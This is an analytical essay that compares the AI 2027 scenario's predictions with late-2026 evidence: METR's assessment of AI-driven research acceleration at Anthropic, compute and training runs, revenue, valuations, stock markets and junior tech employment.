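Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argued that the eightfold rise still implies a large uplift. If coding were half of a researcher's job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the number of finished projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers have found ways around the bottleneck. Every economic model Kwa tried put the uplift per researcher above 2, assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagreed with him, and the assumption is doubtful because when code takes no effort to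 write, people can easily write longer code or test ideas that weren't worth testing before. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

Results on set tasks avoid the problem of padding. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited these figures. The speed test also suits AI unusually well, because a program can measure every attempt immediately.

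In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. If we take the index literally and assume Claude did a typical 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the earlier formula still gives a modest uplift of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Claude also assists with much of the work that people lead, so the index leaves out some of its contribution.

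OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The label fits the October results discussed earlier, in which OpenAI's agents completed about a third of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Such a system can save time if its failures are easy to spot, but it cannot run a research programme. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress".

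### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most important evidence on research uplift is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and years of data on algorithmic efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

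The main public measurement comes from METR, which compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They rose 1.9 times as fast after October (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the models gained in one year nearly what would have taken two at the old rate. The result is partly due to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which excluded the newest of the three, according to Infobae.

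METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based on this measurement and everything else its staff saw. Most of those who worked on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people rather than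 working alone. That role is closer to Agent-1's than to that of the fictional models of 2027.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no significant obstacle, but it had changed its mind about several possible obstacles as it learned more and was not confident in the result.

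### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

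Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a less convincing one for hiding the reasoning that attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, the figure needed for the comparison with AI 2027. However, if that reasoning consists of examples of what the models discovered, it may be impossible to disclose it without revealing the methods.

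Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But a doubling of progress because of AI is a threshold in its safety policy, by which point it plans to have strengthened its protection against theft and its monitoring of AI development. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though with less confidence than before. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators.

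In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. So with access to the company's data, METR arrived at a higher number than Anthropic had been willing to publish, which counts against the suspicion that METR merely repeated Anthropic's marketing.

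### From a doubling to "5 months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's conclusion into a figure they could compare with the scenario. They needed the part of the acceleration that AI had caused, because only that part can feed on itself as AI improves. They put it at 1.7. Two simple calculations give almost the same answer. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's part is

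1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply together, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

METR's 1.7 and the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 measure different things. The 1.9 applies only to software research, while METR measured the improvement of whole models, which also benefit from more computing power. The half-and-half rule from the earlier example puts both figures on the same scale.

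| | Research uplift | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Scenario, end of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Anthropic, October 2026, AI's part only | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Scenario, January 2027, with Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |

If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic was therefore ahead of the scenario, though it is less clear by how much. Anthropic's figure in the table falls between the scenario's values for December and January, which would be a lead of two or three months. With a lead of five months, the figure would match the scenario's value for about March or April 2027.

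Diminishing returns may explain the difference. The scenario's uplift compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past. As researchers use up the easier discoveries, they need more effort to maintain the old pace. An uplift of 3 over working without AI would then mean less than double the past pace, and the scenario would reach METR's level later than the table suggests.

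The inputs affect the result more than this refinement does. If AI caused only half of the doubling, its contribution is a factor of 1.5 and research uplift is 2, about the scenario's value at the turn of the year. If the true acceleration is 1.3, at the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of it, research uplift is about 1.5. The scenario has that value in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than half a year behind. "Five months ahead" is a fair central estimate, but METR's uncertainty allows for a substantial lag.

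The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. In the spring, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz was puzzled by the surprise because, as he wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

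### The case for doubt

Benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about a company's whole research effort, and METR's warning about easily checked tasks applies to the figure of 1.9. But the figure could also be too low, because according to METR the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and that other choices in the analysis moved it between 1.1 and 2.9. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If 1.4 is also closer to the truth for Anthropic, AI's 80% share implies a research uplift of about 1.6, and the scenario is again ahead of reality.

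Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, approached the question from the researchers' side. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster people would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Computing power supplies part of that progress, so research on algorithms has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, then

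research uplift = √(labour uplift),

and an uplift of 3 requires labour to go nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra put the requirement at 4 to 9 times. She raised it to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as progress accelerates. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

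Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The calculation also squares its input, so almost any survey result could be made to fit. Before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find, an overall speed of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of about 2.6, and a speed of 3 requires 25.

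A sceptic can apply the same calculation to METR's spring survey, where the highest median gain in value was 2. A labour uplift of 2 gives a research uplift of 1.41 and an overall speed of 1.2, below the scenario's level for early 2026. If the doubling is real, either Anthropic's researchers gain far more than other people do, or their gains grew enormously between spring and autumn. Both are possible, since they had unreleased models and could use far more computing power to run them than outside users can.

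Those unreleased models also continue the steeper trend after Mythos, which makes the acceleration hard to dismiss as a single jump. With public models alone, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off improvement and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders will be able to test the internal models' scores if Anthropic releases the models, but the 80% that METR attributes to AI will remain a guess until Anthropic publishes more of the evidence behind it.

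## Computing power, spending, revenue and valuations

In AI 2027, about half of AI progress comes from computing power, and OpenBrain can keep adding chips only if customers and investors keep paying for them. By early December 2026, real companies had roughly matched the scenario's figures for total computing power, and one had earned far more revenue than the scenario predicted. The largest known training runs, company valuations and the stock market had all grown less than predicted.

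### Chips and gigawatts

A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. H100-equivalents measure how much capacity a company has at one time. One H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. Gigawatts measure the electricity that data centres draw, which is useful because OpenAI discloses its capacity in that form. The units are related by

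training compute = chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds.

In late 2025, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, has spent $100 billion on them and draws 2 gigawatts. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this network could train a model with 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. At 30% of the chips' top speed,

2.5 million × 10^15 × 0.3 × 13 million seconds ≈ 10^28,

so every chip would have to work on one model for five months. *AI 2027* calls 10^28 a thousand times the total for GPT-4, but by the scenario's own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, it is only 500 times.

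Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, almost exactly what the scenario predicted. But its estimate of OpenAI's chips, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, is 30% below the 2.5 million predicted for OpenBrain, and the top of its 90% confidence interval is 2.19 million. At the scenario's assumed growth rate of 3.4 times a year, a 30% shortfall is a lag of three or four months.

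OpenAI could match the power figure and miss the chip figure because the scenario's chips use less power, about 800 watts per H100-equivalent compared with nearly 1,100 in Epoch's estimates. Epoch estimates the number of chips partly from disclosed power, so its chip count would be wrong if its assumption about watts per chip were wrong.

The shortfall also disappears if OpenAI is measured against the scenario's other figure. Dean gives the leading company 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, and OpenAI had slightly more. He thought OpenAI had 460,000 at the end of 2024, but Epoch estimates 386,000. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5 times in 2025, faster than Dean expected.

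Spending was also on schedule. Dean expected the leading company's computing to cost $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Dean also forecast that the world would spend $400 billion on data centres in 2025. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced $320 billion of spending between them, which made that forecast less bold.

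In the scenario, OpenBrain needs 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to reach the low double digits of gigawatts during 2027, and uses 12 gigawatts by the end of that year as an example. If OpenAI grew steadily towards 12 gigawatts, it would have about 4.8 at the end of 2026, two or three months behind the scenario. That would still satisfy the looser prediction in the scenario's footnotes that the 2-gigawatt network would "at least double through 2026".

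### The training run that did not grow

OpenBrain uses its chips for much larger training runs. Agent-0, its public model in late 2025, takes 10^27 FLOP to train. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 by February 2026, and Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 by March 2027.

The largest publicly known training runs of 2025 were smaller than Agent-0's. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on about 100,000 H100s. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened the question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) in September, Epoch's largest estimate was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project still believed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was then a year old. If so, the largest run used about a tenth as much compute as Agent-1's.

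OpenAI had enough chips in 2025 for a training run the size of Agent-0's. If its capacity grew steadily through the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 30% of top speed. A run the size of Agent-0's would use about 12% of that, and one the size of GPT-4.5's less than 4%.

Dean assumed that in 2025 the leading company would use 40% of its computing power for training runs, 30% for serving customers and 5% for research experiments. According to Epoch, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for serving customers and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of its computing spending on research and training had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. Dean had called his breakdown a best guess, not an informed forecast.

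OpenAI also seems to have found cheaper ways to improve its models. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all came from further training of one base model. This makes the size of a training run harder to define, because Dean's totals include both the initial training on text and the later training. Counting only the initial training gives a bigger shortfall than counting all the training that went into GPT-5.1.

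The location of the chips may have mattered too. Dean thought OpenAI could not have trained a much larger model in 2024 because its chips were spread among at least three suppliers and not well enough connected. In the scenario, OpenBrain solves this problem with billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable. Real companies still rent from several cloud providers, so their total capacity may be much larger than what they can use to train one model.

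All of this is uncertain because companies seldom publish their training compute. The AI Futures Project called its uncertainty extremely wide and said it could not rule out a larger run. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Bigger training runs reduce it, but so do better algorithms and data, so outsiders can't work out the size of a run from perplexity alone.

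The forecast for the largest run was therefore probably wrong for 2025, and nobody outside the companies can confidently grade it for late 2026. If METR was right that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, the forecast was also less important than it seemed in the scenario.

### Annual revenue and run rate

AI 2027's forecasts for 2026 mix annual revenue with run rates. The scenario gives $35 billion in revenue for the year, and Dean's table gives $45 billion. Dean's text gives a December run rate of $50 billion, and the AI Futures Project's February grading gives $55 billion.

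These figures don't all fit together. If a company's run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from R₀ to R₁ during a year, then

revenue for the year = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀).

If the run rate grows from $18 billion, the forecast for the end of 2025, to $55 billion in December 2026, revenue for 2026 would be about $33 billion. That is close to the $35 billion figure, but Dean's $45 billion would require a run rate of about $91 billion by December. A fair grader would compare run rates with the $55 billion figure, and annual revenue with the $35 billion and $45 billion figures.

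OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 was slightly above the forecast. The scenario's prediction for the whole industry was too low. It predicted that AI companies' revenues would triple during 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

OpenAI needed to grow its revenue 2.75 times in 2026 to reach $55 billion, after growing it about 3.6 times in 2025. The best figures for 2026 are Anthropic's, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) gives about $33 billion for the first nine months. Head Topics'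 *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* (2026) reports a revenue run rate of $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

Companies choose how to calculate their run rates, but Anthropic's can be checked against its booked revenue. It booked almost $17 billion from July to September, equal to about $67 billion a year, which is consistent with a run rate that had reached $71 billion by the end of September.

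Anthropic had therefore passed $55 billion well before the end of the year. If the scenario's run rate kept growing about threefold a year, it would reach $81 billion in early May 2027. Anthropic reached that level six months sooner, which is about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. Even if Anthropic's growth had stopped after October, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, more than either figure for OpenBrain.

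FutureSearch's revenue forecast for the scenario now looks conservative as well. It projected that OpenBrain would reach $100 billion in mid-2027, four years after passing $1 billion, which would be faster than any company had done. Anthropic's run rate was about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024. If it kept adding $10 billion a month, it would pass $100 billion around the end of 2026, two years later.

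### Valuations before and after the listing

Relative to *AI 2027*'s predictions, valuations grew more slowly than revenue. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than the scenario predicted for its fictional company, OpenBrain. *AI 2027* then put OpenBrain at $1 trillion by the end of 2025 and $2.5 trillion in 2026. No AI developer had reached $1 trillion in a private funding round by May 2026, when Anthropic's last one valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). TheWrap gives $900 billion for the same round, perhaps because it leaves out the newly invested money, and says the deal put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

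On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. By 1 December the shares had reached $110.76, after briefly falling below $83 the week before, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). At that price the company is worth about $2 trillion including those extra shares, or 80% of the scenario's $2.5 trillion. The shares would have to reach about $138 to match the scenario.

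| Date | Anthropic's value, counting all share rights | When OpenBrain reaches it | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | June 2026 | 0.73 |
| 1 December 2026 | About $2 trillion | October 2026 | 0.90 |

The table assumes OpenBrain's valuation grows at a steady rate from $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion during 2026. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, the grade can change by a fifth in two weeks without any change in the technology.

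SpaceX, which merged with xAI, listed in June at $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic's opening valuation. But much of that value comes from rockets and satellites, and Epoch estimated that SpaceX's AI arm had the least computing power of the five American developers it covered. OpenAI has no market price yet. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not plan to list until 2027, and Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns.

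### The stock market's 8%

In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants. At the close on 2 December, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 8.1% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). It would have to rise another 20% in four weeks to match the forecast.

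AI companies were not leading the market either. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index was up 6.2%, while the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies was up 12.1%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) described investors moving out of technology and into health care.

A steep drop in November caused part of the shortfall. The Business Times attributed the drop to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and strong Democratic gains in the midterm elections. Circular financing means chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend the money on the investors' products. Nvidia had removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal scandal, and Mowshowitz writes that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him. After a partial recovery, Nvidia's shares were still about 34% below their October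 record.

Higher interest rates also hurt share prices. The American government was paying more than 5% on its ten-year debt, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week. Interest rates and Huang's troubles are both weak evidence about what AI can do.

The price of the S&P 500 had fallen to about 17 times its companies' expected profits, the lowest level since 2023. At 20.4 times the same expected profits, the index would have been up 30%. So the forecast may have failed more because investors paid less for each dollar of expected profit than because expected profits were too low.

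The forecast also assumed that investors could buy OpenBrain's shares. Anthropic began trading only on 19 November, so the increase in its value earlier in the year did not lift the stock indices. These explanations are reasonable, but the 30% forecast was unconditional and will almost certainly be wrong.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

The authors consider revenue and valuation decent indicators of how much real-world value AI provides. In August, Lifland and colleagues went further and used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. The other two were time horizon and coding uplift, and they preferred coding uplift. The three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, but all three feed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be.

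Revenue avoids one weakness of benchmarks, where a model can score well on tasks nobody would pay for. By the end of September, 11,900 customers were each bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. A few large partners passing money back and forth could not explain an increase across so many customers.

TheWrap reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 4% of revenue, so the company was not simply selling its models far below cost. Business Today reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year and attributes it to the cost of computing. But computing costs would normally count towards the operating loss as well, so most of the $80 billion must come from something else, probably accounting adjustments.

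The increase in revenue can't all have come from one company taking customers from another, which can happen without AI becoming more useful. Anthropic's run rate in October was 2.7 times the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ten months earlier, so the three companies' total would have grown at least that much even if the other two had lost every customer.

Timing is the harder problem, because companies may buy AI before they know whether it helps. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations reporting any profit from AI did not rise between 2025 and 2026. Companies may also be slow to buy AI that already works. Epoch discussed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Most of the survey results supported him, but revenue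 grew faster than either group expected.

Revenue would become a worse guide to AI capabilities from January 2027 in the scenario, when OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and customers are no longer paying for its best model. OpenBrain's capabilities could then jump while revenue grew slowly, or revenue could keep rising from sales of older models. Strong revenue fits the rapid AI progress that Dean assumed, but it could also come from a very useful coding assistant that never becomes able to direct research.

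### Reading OpenBrain as Anthropic

Graders usually compare OpenBrain with OpenAI because Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading company. The grades change if OpenBrain is compared with Anthropic, which was the more natural choice by late 2026 because it had the higher valuation and the strongest evidence of AI speeding up its research.

| Measure | Scenario | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
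| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 2.5 million (Dean: 1.6 million) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | At most $10.4 billion |
| Revenue booked in 2025 | $14 billion | – | $4.58 billion |
| Run rate, late 2026 | $55 billion by December | – | $81 billion in October |
| Valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | – | About $2 trillion on 1 December |

Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was at most $10.4 billion, which is the three companies' combined $30.4 billion minus OpenAI's $20 billion. Anthropic was well behind the scenario then, with less than half of OpenBrain's chips and a third of its revenue for the year. Ten months later, it was half a year ahead of the scenario on revenue. The scenario scores well in both years if a grader compares it with OpenAI for 2025 and Anthropic for 2026, but no single company matched it well in both.

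The scenario allows this to some extent, because OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads. But OpenBrain leads by at least three months, and the AI Futures Project's February grading put the real gap at about two months at most. A reader of that grading objected that different companies were ahead in different areas, so none clearly led. That may be true of what the models can do, but OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in computing power and revenue at the end of 2025, with about 1.5 times the chips and at least 1.9 times the revenue run rate.

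The choice of company matters less for compute than it used to, because a company with enough money can rent chips from others. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose AI models compete with its own. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing over the coming decades, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Its share sale and a private placement alongside it raised more than $107 billion, enough to cover that first year. Dean expected the leading company's computing to cost $100 billion in 2027. Anthropic has already committed to spending 70% of that in a year, though it still has to find enough working data centres to spend it on.

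## Jobs for programmers and young workers

*AI 2027* makes most of its claims about work in a few sentences of its late-2026 chapter, "AI Takes Some Jobs". In the scenario, AI has started to take jobs but has also created new ones. The market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", because AIs "can do everything taught by a CS degree", while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work are "making a killing". The chapter opens with the release of Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular uses. This model presumably brings AI to enough employers to affect the job market.

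The price is the only number in these predictions. Payroll records and surveys can measure employment, hiring and base pay, but they can't show on their own that AI caused a change. Earnings from managing AIs are harder to measure because that work is rarely a job title, and no standard test covers everything in a computer science degree.

### A 19% gap without mass unemployment

The most detailed employment figures come from three Stanford researchers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew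 about 10% in the other three. The gap is

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. This doesn't mean 19% of them lost their jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group in 2022, so the change for the whole group was

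0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%.

This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the fall in its exposed jobs amounts to less than 0.7% of all employment in the sample. Total employment rose about 6% over the same period.

The gap came from differences in hiring, not from more dismissals. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than in 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. When a firm doesn't replace a junior employee who leaves, nobody is laid off, and the graduate it would have hired may take less suitable work elsewhere and so not be counted as unemployed.

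The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment rose somewhat over three years among both young graduates and young non-graduates. It concluded that AI was unlikely to be the cause because young non-graduates are much less exposed to it. But some jobs that non-graduates hold, such as bookkeeping clerk and receptionist, are also exposed to AI, and the Stanford team found that exposed jobs had declined even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

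The gap has grown more slowly than it appears from the headlines. Earlier versions of the Stanford study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events affecting whole firms. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, so most of it existed within three months of the scenario's publication.

### Is the gap real, and is AI the cause?

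ADP's customers are not typical of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree much more closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. The Stanford result is therefore more reliable for white-collar work such as programming than for the whole economy.

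Attributing the gap to AI is harder. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have been hurting young graduates. Or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the formal knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

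Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), they found that the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. They argue that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer experienced people.

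The occupations most suited to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share between occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the remote work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared. The early timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

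The Stanford team repeated the analysis as closely as it could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The two studies use different records and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and career history. Neither approach is clearly better. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline, but it is a less plausible explanation for a gap that was still widening in June 2026. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025, before coding agents had gained most of their users.

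Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare employers that use it with those that don't. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This is weak evidence against the view that AI simply replaces junior workers, because growing firms have more money for both software and staff. In the Stanford data, by contrast, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most in the states where people used Anthropic's Claude most. This comparison is also weak, because states differ in many other ways.

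Some evidence also supports the scenario's prediction of new jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for writing and translation fell sharply.

### Junior programmers' vacancies and pay

The Stanford team found that young people's employment declined substantially in some occupations, including software development. But the gap is about as large when computer occupations are excluded, so the decline isn't limited to programmers, whom the scenario singles out.

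Software job postings, however, have risen since mid-2025, according to figures discussed by the blogger Haldar, while the number of young people employed in exposed occupations has fallen. Both can be true if employers want experienced engineers, or advertise jobs they don't fill. *The CS Degree Isn't Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is* (2026), from WashU's careers service, reports that postings for entry-level software engineers rose roughly 47% between late 2023 and late 2024 while hiring into those roles fell about 73%. If those figures are roughly right, the turmoil was well under way before the scenario came out.

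Computer science graduates still do better than most. According to WashU, fewer than 20% of recent engineering graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, compared with 42% of all recent graduates. A shortage of junior programming jobs therefore doesn't mean the degree has lost its value, although graduates may have to use it in another occupation.

*AI has torched the market for junior programmers* argues that official statistics miss a boom in coding because a marketing manager who builds her own software with AI is still counted as a marketing manager. If so, junior programmers could be losing work to colleagues in other jobs as well as to AI.

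The data show little sign of a pay boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base-pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs. However, base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a well-paid engineer's income. The trends also average the pay of people who are good at managing AI with that of people who aren't, so they could easily hide large rewards for a few.

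### Everything a degree teaches

The claim about computer science degrees concerns what AI can do, so a weak job market can't confirm it. The longest tasks on which METR could reliably measure AI would take a person about 16 hours. Many homework assignments are shorter than that, but a final-year project can take months. Students also learn to work in teams and defend their designs. The claim is probably still false if "everything" includes these, but it may well be true if "everything" means set exercises with answers a program can check.

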